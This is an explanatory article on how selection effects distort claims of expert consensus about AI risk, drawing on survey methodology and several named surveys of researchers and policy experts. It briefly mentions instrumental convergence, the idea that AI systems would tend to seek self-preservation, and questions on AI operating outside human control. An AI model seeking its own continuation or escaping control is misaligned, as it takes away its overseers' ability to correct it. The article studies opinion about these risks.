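# Selection effects in claims of expert consensus about AI

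## What a claim of expert consensus says, and where selection enters

A claim of expert consensus about artificial intelligence (AI) reports what specialists in the field think, usually in a phrase such as "most AI researchers expect" or "experts agree". Such claims draw on the views of people who chose to answer a survey, sign a letter, join a panel or trade in a market. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people observed differ systematically from the people one wants to know about.

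Two large surveys give very different pictures of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed researchers in 2023 and found that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

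These results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here, so some of the gap comes from the questions. Some may also come from who was invited to take each survey and who replied. A headline about "what AI experts think" leaves out both explanations.

### An invented field of 100 experts

Suppose a field has 100 experts, 40 of whom are worried about an AI catastrophe. These 100 are the target population, the people whose opinion the consensus claim is meant to describe. No directory of them exists, so a pollster uses a conference's author list, which includes 80 of them. That list is the sampling frame, the list from which the pollster invites people. The other 20 experts are not on it, perhaps because they work at companies that publish little, so they have no chance of being invited. Twelve of those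 20 are worried, which leaves 28 worried experts among the 80.

The pollster writes to all 80. Twenty-four start the questionnaire, and the 20 who finish it are the respondents. The response rate, the share of those invited who answer, is 25% if the pollster counts finished questionnaires and 30% if she counts started ones. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Response Rates Overview* (2022), the survey literature often treated response, cooperation and completion rates as interchangeable until the profession settled on standard definitions in the late 1990s.

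Now suppose that worried experts are more willing to reply, so 12 of the 28 finish the questionnaire, compared with 8 of the 52 who are not worried.

| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population (100) | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Sampling frame (80) | 28 | 52 | 35% |
| Respondents (20) | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The pollster announces that most experts are worried when most are not, even though everybody answered honestly. Non-response bias is the gap between the respondents' average and the average of everyone invited, which here is 25 percentage points. The incomplete list pushed the figure 5 points the other way, so the final error is 20 points.

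If 7 of the 28 and 13 of the 52 had replied, the response rate would still have been 25%, but the non-response bias would have been zero. For this reason, AAPOR's *Standard Definitions*, the profession's handbook on these rates, warns that a response rate alone cannot show how much non-response error a survey has, or whether it has any.

The 20 respondents are also an example of opt-in participation, in which people choose to take part, either unprompted or by accepting an invitation that most others decline. If the pollster had instead posted a link in a newsletter, nobody would know how many experts saw it and did not respond. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* that when participants volunteer, the chance that any given person takes part is effectively unknown. Inviting people at random helps only partly. Bailey and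 Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, distinguish random contact from a random sample because the researcher controls whom to contact, but the people contacted decide whether to reply.

A large sample does not fix this problem. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. Baker and colleagues note that the magazine had picked the winner correctly in every election from 1920 until then, which shows that a flawed method can give correct results for years.

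### Describing opinion and estimating the truth

"Most AI researchers think catastrophe is a real possibility" can be a statement about what researchers believe, regardless of whether they are right. A journalist who suspects that a few loud voices misrepresent the field would want to know this. Supporting the claim then requires a representative sample, in which opinions are distributed much as they are in the target population.

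A legislator is likely to hear the same sentence as evidence about AI, and to reason that if the people who know the subject think catastrophe is possible, it probably is. For that purpose, it matters whether the respondents are accurate and whether they reached their views independently of one another, not whether they are typical of their field.

A result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how much a majority's reliability depends on those two conditions, even when the vote count could be the same. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each judge's chance is 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. If all 101 took their opinion from the same teacher, who is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right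 60% of the time.

A sample can therefore describe expert opinion accurately without being evidence about what will happen. Suppose all 100 invented experts reply, so the survey correctly reports that 40% of the field is worried. If none of them has any skill at foreseeing events decades away, that 40% carries no information about the chance of a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues concede much of this about their own respondents, who are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. They don't treat the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth, but they do consider them one useful piece of evidence among several.

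Conversely, five forecasters with excellent records, each working alone, might produce the best available estimate of some risk. If they were all economists from one city, their estimate would be no evidence of what AI researchers believe. Similarly, an election pollster asks people how they will vote, while a betting market, as Baker and colleagues explain, draws on people's predictions of who will win. The bettors may be very different from the electorate and still predict the result correctly.

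Independence is the trickier of the two conditions. Experts who think for themselves can still go wrong together, for instance if they all reason carefully from the same faulty data. *Value of independence between experts*, a philosophy paper, makes this point against Finnur Dellsén's purported proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable. It argues that the proof confuses autonomy with statistical independence, and that groups are instead protected from error when their members test a hypothesis from a wider range of critical viewpoints. Agreement within a field can come from shared knowledge, but also from a shared bias or a common opponent.

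The two survey teams disagree partly about what a survey should try to do. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had privileged access to truths about the future, and set out to describe their attitudes instead. Yet they close by urging policymakers and researchers to work on risks already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A description of opinion can support that advice only with the further premise that what worries researchers most is also what most deserves attention.

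### Five points where selection enters

Selection can affect who enters the field, who is on the list of people invited to take part, who answers, whose answers get more weight, and who stays to the end of the study.

People choose a field partly because of what they already believe. Someone convinced that machine intelligence is a dead end has little reason to spend a career on it, while someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to go into AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from doing harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to read the arguments. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate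 these explanations, which would require following the same people over time. This self-selection may be the most serious selection effect when expert opinion is used to estimate the truth, and even a perfect response rate would not remove it. It is not an error when a survey is used only to describe opinion in the field, since the field consists of whoever is in it.

Selection next enters through the list of people to survey. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from preprint authors, while Grace and colleagues invited authors from leading conferences and a journal. A company researcher who publishes nothing appears on neither list. Baker and colleagues suggest the term "exclusion bias" for cases where the vast majority of a target population has no chance of inclusion, because they think the usual term, "coverage error", sounds too mild.

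When a topic attracts a particular crowd, survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which asked nearly the same question about extinction or severe disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap, but the audience was also a different population, the wording had changed slightly, people ticked ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The gap is a reason for caution about self-selected groups, but it doesn't measure how much self-selection affects the results.

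After experts give their answers, someone decides how much each answer counts. Newspapers do this informally when they quote famous people. A more formal method is peer ranking, which selects or weights experts according to what other experts think of them. In a market, answers count in proportion to the money behind them. Equal weighting is also a choice. Only about a tenth of the researchers polled by Grace and colleagues said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, and their answers counted the same as everyone else's.

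Finally, some participants drop out. In the 2022 edition of the survey by Grace and colleagues, 536 of 738 respondents reached the end. Dropouts distort the result more in a panel that meets repeatedly. If six of ten members agree with a statement and three of the four dissenters quit, agreement rises from 60% to 86% without anyone changing their mind. The panel may also lose the dropouts' reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts, panel members wrote comments alongside their ratings in the second and third rounds, so anyone who dropped out after the first round left no such comments for the others to consider.

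### Why questions about AI are hard cases

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, stress that nobody has a record of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) comparable to that of weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether they were right. They define AGI mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It had not arrived when they wrote, so there was nothing to score. They cite an older analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many historical predictions were informal and vague, which limits the conclusions they can support. A good record on short-term questions is some help, but it may not carry over to events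 without precedent. Forecasts on some other questions are even harder to check. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would remain to check them, and there is no agreed test that could settle who was right about machine consciousness.

People also disagree about who the experts are. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no training in forecasting. Superforecasters, people chosen for an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, can forecast but mostly don't know the technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group deserves, yet the choice can change an estimate about eightfold. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Restricting the panel to people who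 have studied AI risk closely would partly determine the answer in advance if worry is what led them to study it.

Experts can also have a professional interest in the views they hold. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts bring money and talent into AI, and that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead their members into the same errors. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk have an interest too, since their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously. These interests weaken agreement as evidence, though they do not make the beliefs false. But excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who know the systems first-hand.

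### Methods for choosing and combining experts

Random sampling gives every member of a population a known, nonzero chance of selection. In the Delphi method, an anonymous panel answers questions over repeated rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Structured elicitation uses a fixed protocol to collect and combine experts' probabilities, often with test questions whose answers the organisers already know. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

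Random sampling is mainly used to describe opinion. Structured elicitation and prediction markets are used to reach accurate answers, so their organisers can reasonably prefer a small or unusual group if it judges well. Delphi panels are hard to place in either category, because readers often take a panel's agreement as the view of the whole field.

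## Deciding which experts to ask

Anyone reporting expert opinion on AI must first decide whose opinion to count, and that choice can affect the result more than any later one. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 AI experts based in the US and 5,410 American adults. They found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Both groups were asked the same question, so its wording cannot explain the 39-point gap.

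Two groups that are both called "experts" are much easier to confuse with each other than AI experts are with the American public. Surveys of several such groups have appeared since 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed its attendees. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, summarises foreign policy experts' answers to questions from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank with its own membership. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed American security practitioners for another think tank, the Institute for Security and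 Technology.

Severin Field led two smaller studies that look more closely at why experts differ. One is a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and the other is a set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

| Survey and date | Who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
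| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 1,013 US-based AI experts | AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% positive |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people from its community, about 20% of them students | Whether scaling up current approaches could lead to AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 of 1,090 people emailed, mostly authors at a machine-learning conference | Agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
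| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 25 of 182 people invited, found through papers, workshops and referrals | Interviews on using AI to automate AI research | 20 named it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% |
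| The same | The same | Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | Median 2033 |
| Brandt and Segal, April–June 2026 | 362 people, 237 of whom finished, emailed through CFR and partner institutes | "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" | 46% concentrated, 54% diffused |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | 111 of 350 people invited through professional networks and referrals, with $150 for finishing | Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |

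### Where the questions differ too much

In the last column, the 33% for security practitioners concerns AI operating outside human control, which could happen without causing a disaster. That figure therefore doesn't show that they are more worried than AI safety leaders, at 25%. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, only one respondent in four gave it a probability of 10% or more.

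The Summit question covers the period to 2100 and doesn't mention AI, so it also includes nuclear war and pandemics. Its respondents also disagreed about what permanent disempowerment means. One did not count a future in which humans as they exist today are gone but considered human preferences still have a major influence. The Summit median is five times the 5% that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers in 2023. Some of that gap surely comes from who attended the Summit, but Grace and colleagues also asked about AI alone, and did so more than two years earlier.

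The figures on AGI are no easier to compare. The Summit organisers defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That includes manual work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer jobs alone. *Tip the Scales*, Landymore's news report on the AAAI survey, describes AGI as a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. AAAI also asked about a method, not a date. A researcher can doubt that scaling (using larger models, more data and more computing power) will be enough and still expect someone to reach AGI by 2033 another way.

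The 76% is also probably a share of those who chose the AGI topic, not of all 475 respondents, because AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over half answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. The embodied AI chapter's author warns readers about self-selection.

CFR's survey questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no questions about extinction or the date of AGI.

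### Groups that answered the same question

Surveys that ask several groups the same question give better evidence of how much the choice of group affects the result. Field asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated averaged 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Safety researchers agreed most that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Surveying only the safety researchers would have suggested that experts take catastrophic risks seriously and think existing methods could produce AGI, both of which the academics tended to doubt.

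All nine averages in the safety column are exact sevenths (11/7 is 1.57 and 25/7 is 3.57), which suggests that they are based on seven people's answers. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran it. A gap of 1.7 points on a scale that spans four points is unlikely to be due to chance, but seven people recruited mainly from one programme cannot represent a whole field.

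The headline result of CFR's survey depended on the age of its respondents. Brandt and Segal report that a slight majority expected the ability to build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, to spread to many countries and organisations. But 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64 expected it to stay with a few, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group was the largest, with 41% of everyone who gave an age. Without them, about 57% would have expected the ability to stay with a few, and the headline would have been the opposite.

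The older experts may be right, but the age of CFR's membership helped determine what was reported as expert opinion, because CFR emailed its own members and those of a network of partner institutes. CFR presented the results in July 2026 as the views of 350 foreign policy experts. About 84% of the respondents who gave a location were in North America.

A group's label can also hide how specialised its members are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their respondents as a cross-section of the American national security establishment, yet 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They say in their limitations section that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far either way, but a sample of any size can be skewed.

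Pew was more careful with its claims. It draws its public sample from a panel recruited at random by post and weighted to match the population (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2025). For the experts, it says only that the results represent those who responded.

The Summit's organisers also warned that their respondents were self-selected, but critics thought the problem went further. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic pointed out that selection also affects the respondents' dates for AGI, since people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders.

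### How people come to be experts

That last criticism applies to any field that people join because of what they believe. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for worrying about an AI catastrophe, and 100 of them find it convincing. Thirty of those 100 go into AI safety, as do 9 of the other 900. The field now has 39 members, and 77% of them are convinced, although none has done any research yet.

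The odds that a member of the field holds a belief equal the odds among everyone who might have joined, multiplied by how many times more likely believers are to join than non-believers. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9 and believers are 30 times more likely to join, so the odds among members are 30 to 9.

AI research likewise attracts people who expect machine intelligence to succeed, so Pew's experts probably had some of their optimism before they became experts. Safety researchers did not each reach their worry independently, nor did AI researchers their confidence. Both groups may still be right. But if one argument brought most of a group's members into the field, the number who accept it adds little evidence beyond the argument itself.

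Selection continues after people become AI researchers. Field and colleagues asked researchers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

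The interviewees had several explanations for this divide. Company researchers mentioned their first-hand experience of fast progress and said managers encouraged discussion of these scenarios. A PhD student said raising them at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. If so, the divide can widen without anyone changing their mind, because each believer who moves raises the share of believers at the companies and lowers it at the universities.

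Twenty-five interviews cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Recruitment also favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Ten interviewees came through professional contacts and referrals, and seven came from searches for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", which would find only critics who thought the idea worth writing a paper about. The interviewers did ask participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, and they explicitly do not claim to have found a consensus.

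Agreement is stronger evidence when selection should have pushed the other way. The AAAI result may be weaker evidence of this kind than it looks. People who build AI for a living might be expected to have faith in current methods, and most respondents did not, but the AAAI community has its own leanings. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, who have less access than companies to the hardware that scaling requires. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Researchers who have spent decades on symbolic methods may see limits that others miss, but they also have a professional reason to hope that scaling fails.

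### Whether study changes minds

Field found a link between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI, but either could cause the other, and the strength of the link varied from one idea to another. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. Knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

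The survey also included an experiment to test whether reading a short text changed respondents' views. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a dramatic warning and the news article produced similar reactions.

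Field nonetheless suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The experiment gives that view little support, although it was a weak test. The reading took less than five minutes, and people it didn't persuade might still change their minds over a year. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last third of the survey.

### Narrow and broad populations

The argument for asking only a narrow group is that most other people are guessing. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. However good they are at building AI, their opinion of arguments that depend on the concept is worth little. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares them to software developers, since developers are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

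The case for surveying a broad population is that people who study a question have usually already decided it is worth studying. Astrologers know far more about astrology than astronomers do, but their agreement that it works convinces few people outside the field. A narrow group can also lack relevant knowledge. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the others about technical machine-learning concepts, and very few AI specialists are trained to judge how governments will behave in a crisis.

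Heart surgeons differ from astrologers in how often results show them their mistakes, since surgeons find out which patients recover. AI safety researchers get similar feedback when they test whether a training method makes a model more honest, so it makes sense to ask them and few others about that. Nobody gets such feedback about human extinction, so no field should be treated as the sole authority on that question. A narrow panel's main advantage there is that its members know the arguments.

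### A procedure for choosing

A pollster who only wants to describe a group's opinion can survey the group the claim names. To check a claim about what "most AI researchers think", the pollster would survey AI researchers, including those who have never thought about the subject. If the aim is to learn about AI itself, it is better to write down what someone would need to know to answer the question, list the fields whose members have that knowledge, and report each field's answers separately.

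| Question | Knowledge it needs | Groups to report separately |
|---|---|---|
| Will scaling current methods produce AGI? | How models improve with size, and what other methods offer | Company researchers; academic machine-learning researchers; researchers in symbolic AI |
| Will AI help someone make a biological weapon? | What models can do, which laboratory steps are hard, and who would try | People who test AI models; biologists with laboratory experience; security specialists |
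| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | AI's abilities, ways to control it, political responses, and how to estimate rare events | AI researchers; AI safety researchers; political scientists and historians; forecasters with scored records |

The question about biological weapons shows why the groups should stay separate. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by this because people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience seemed to agree much less in conversation.

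That is only an impression, but suppose a survey found agreement of 70% among security specialists and 40% among biologists. A pooled panel of 80 specialists and 20 biologists would report 64% agreement, while one of 20 specialists and 80 biologists would report 46%. The choice of panelists would determine whether "most experts" agreed. Readers given separate figures for the two groups would see that the biologists, who know the laboratory work, are less convinced, and this is the disagreement most worth investigating.

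The pollster should define each group before seeing any answers, and the definition should not depend on people's opinions. "Has published on AI safety" is a better criterion than "is concerned about AI safety", though it does not remove selection into the field. Each group's size should appear beside its result, so that readers can see when an average is based on seven people. Self-rated knowledge can help divide an existing sample. In CFR's survey, according to Brandt and Segal, 39% of those who rated themselves claimed good or deep familiarity with technical developments in AI, and 73% claimed it for international relations. Predicting whether advanced AI will spread to dozens of countries draws on both kinds of knowledge, so separate results for each group would have been more useful than a single split of 46 to 54.

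## Calculating how far voluntary participation can bias a result

Some of the experts a pollster invites will not answer, and she cannot infer their views from the answers she has. Arithmetic can still show how far off the result could be and what a reader must assume to trust it.

The average opinion of everyone invited combines the respondents with the people who stayed silent:

average of everyone invited = (share who respond × respondents' average) + (share who do not × non-respondents' average)

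Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the non-response bias:

bias = share who do not respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

In the invented field of 100 experts, 60 of the 80 people invited did not respond. Sixteen of those 60 were worried, or 27%, compared with 60% of the respondents. Multiplying this 33-point gap by the nonresponse rate of three-quarters gives a bias of 25 points, the same as before.

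A survey with a high response rate can be more biased than one with a low rate. In a made-up example from Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. If 95% of people respond and the rest spend an average of $501, the survey's estimate is $15 too low. If only 60% respond but the rest spend an average of $228, the estimate is $10.80 too low.

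Real surveys behave similarly. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), Groves and Peytcheva (2008) combined 59 specialised studies of non-response and found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias. One reason is that the gap between respondents and non-respondents varies from question to question. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2017) compared Pew's telephone polls, which had response rates of about 9%, with surveys that had much higher rates. The polls' estimates of the share of Americans who identify with each main party differed from those of a long-running face-to-face survey by only about 1.5 points on average. But the polls overstated the share of adults who take part in a sports or recreation organisation by about 16 points, probably because people who join clubs are also more willing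 to answer surveys.

### The widest possible range

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and 38% of those respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. These figures approximate the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% was the lowest result for outcomes as bad as human extinction.

With a 15% response rate and 38% of respondents holding that view, the share among everyone invited would be 5.7% if none of the non-respondents held it and 90.7% if all of them did. The width of this range, 85 points, always equals the share of people who did not respond, so inviting more people narrows it only if a larger proportion of them answer.

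A survey answered by fewer than half of those invited therefore cannot prove, without further assumptions, that most of them hold a particular view. Even if every respondent to this survey had agreed, it would have established the opinion of only 15% of the people on the list.

The range is hard to dispute because it requires no assumptions about the non-respondents, but for the same reason it includes some very unlikely cases. At the bottom end, 38% of respondents are concerned and none of the non-respondents are. To get a more useful range, the pollster has to assume something about how concern affects the decision to respond.

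### When concerned people are more likely to respond

The simplest assumption is that concerned people are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Responding then works like joining a field in the previous section: the odds that a respondent is concerned are k times the odds among everyone invited. To recover the true odds, the pollster divides the observed odds by k. With 38% of respondents concerned, the observed odds are 38 to 62. If k is 2, the true odds are 19 to 62, so the true share is 23%. With p as the observed share, the general formula is:

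true share = p / (p + k(1 − p))

| k | Response rate of concerned people | Response rate of everyone else | True share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 11% | 17% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1/2 | 10% | 21% | 55% |

All four rows would produce the same survey result: a 15% response rate, with 38% of respondents concerned. In the last row, concerned researchers are half as likely to respond as others, so most researchers are concerned even though most respondents are not. That could happen if researchers tired of hearing about catastrophe responded to object, or if concerned researchers at AI companies were wary of giving their views to outsiders.

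The same formula can test any claim about what "most experts" think, because the true share falls to exactly half when k equals p/(1 − p). The highest figure that Grace and colleagues reported was 51%, and that majority disappears if concerned people were 4% more likely to respond. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The true split could still be even, but only if doubters were more than three times as likely to respond as other people.

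### Why interest in the topic matters most

The pollster cannot work out k from the answers, so has to judge it from what is known about why people take part. Interest in the subject is one of the best-studied reasons. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* sets out a theory in which non-response causes error when the survey's topic affects the decision to take part. The theory predicts that people interested in the topic will be more likely to take part, and that paying participants will weaken this tendency.

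Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, review several studies that fit the theory. In one experiment, researchers got a higher response rate when they didn't mention that the survey was about politics. In another study, people interested in politics were less likely to drop out of political surveys that ran over several rounds.

Lack of interest in the topic can bias a survey more than most reasons for not responding, because it is likely to be related to the answers being measured. A survey probably keeps the same mix of opinions when researchers miss it because they are on holiday, but it loses mainly sceptics when researchers ignore it because the invitation mentions the risks of AI and they think the subject is silly. Pew's polls may have measured party support well because, as Keeter and colleagues found, party affiliation did not appear to affect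 whether people took part.

People who strongly reject a claim may be as keen to answer a survey as people who strongly accept it, so interest does not always push the result in one direction. Suppose 20% of researchers in a field are alarmed about AI, 20% are dismissive and 60% have no firm view. If the two groups with firm views are twice as likely to respond as the undecided, each will make up 29% of respondents, and the undecided will make up 43%. The survey would still show the correct ratio of alarmed to dismissive researchers, but it would make the field look more divided than it is and overstate the share who are alarmed by 9 percentage points.

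### Meng's three sources of error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same bias in a way that shows what a large sample is worth. He splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ (rho), measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people respond and what their answer is or would have been. The second factor depends on data quantity, expressed as f, the share of the population that responds. The third, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of opinions in the population and measures the difficulty of the problem. If everybody thought the same, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough.

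Meng's formula takes two steps to derive. The respondents' average minus the population's average equals the covariance between whether people respond and what their answers are, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula. Because this is algebra, it holds however the researchers recruited people, as long as the recorded answers are accurate. For the 80 people invited in the invented field, ρ is 0.30, the quantity term is 1.73 and σ is 0.48, and their product is again 25 points.

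In a random sample where everyone responds, ρ differs from zero only by chance and tends to get closer to zero as the population grows. When people decide whether to respond, ρ need not be close to zero, even in a large population.

Meng then calculates the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error. When the bias is small but still outweighs chance, the equivalent sample size is approximately:

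f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

With a 15% response rate and a ρ of 0.05, the answer is 0.176 divided by 0.0025, or about 71. The 2,778 people who took part in Grace and colleagues' survey would then give about as accurate a result as 71 randomly chosen researchers who all replied. This assumes all 2,778 answered the same question, but Grace and colleagues put most questions to only some of them.

In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 17.6% of concerned researchers responded, compared with 13.8% of the others, so k is less than 1.3. Even this small difference would raise the share of concerned researchers from a true value of about 32% to 38% in the survey. The usual margin of error for 2,778 random answers is only about 2 points either way, so the published range would be 36% to 40%, which excludes the true share. If k were 2, ρ would be about 0.14, and the 2,778 answers would be only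 about as accurate as eight or nine random ones.

The formula for the equivalent sample uses the share of people who respond, not the number. In a field ten times as large, with the same response rate and the same ρ, 27,780 answers would still be equivalent to a random sample of about 71, but the reported margin of error would shrink to about half a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

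Like k, ρ cannot be calculated from the responses alone, because everyone in the data responded. The calculation also requires the true answer for the whole population. Elections provide that answer, and Meng used the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people. No comparable result exists for what AI researchers believe.

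### Large surveys that got vaccination wrong

Health authorities count vaccine doses, which gave researchers another rare chance to check surveys against actual numbers. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

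| Survey | How it recruited people | Typical number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook (unrelated to the Delphi method) | Facebook news feeds | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Text messages and emails | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10. The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had none. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address.

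Surveys in other countries had similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 answers and one with a median of 2,700. The larger survey overstated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points and the smaller one by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overstated vaccination, but some understated it.

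A small survey can still be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

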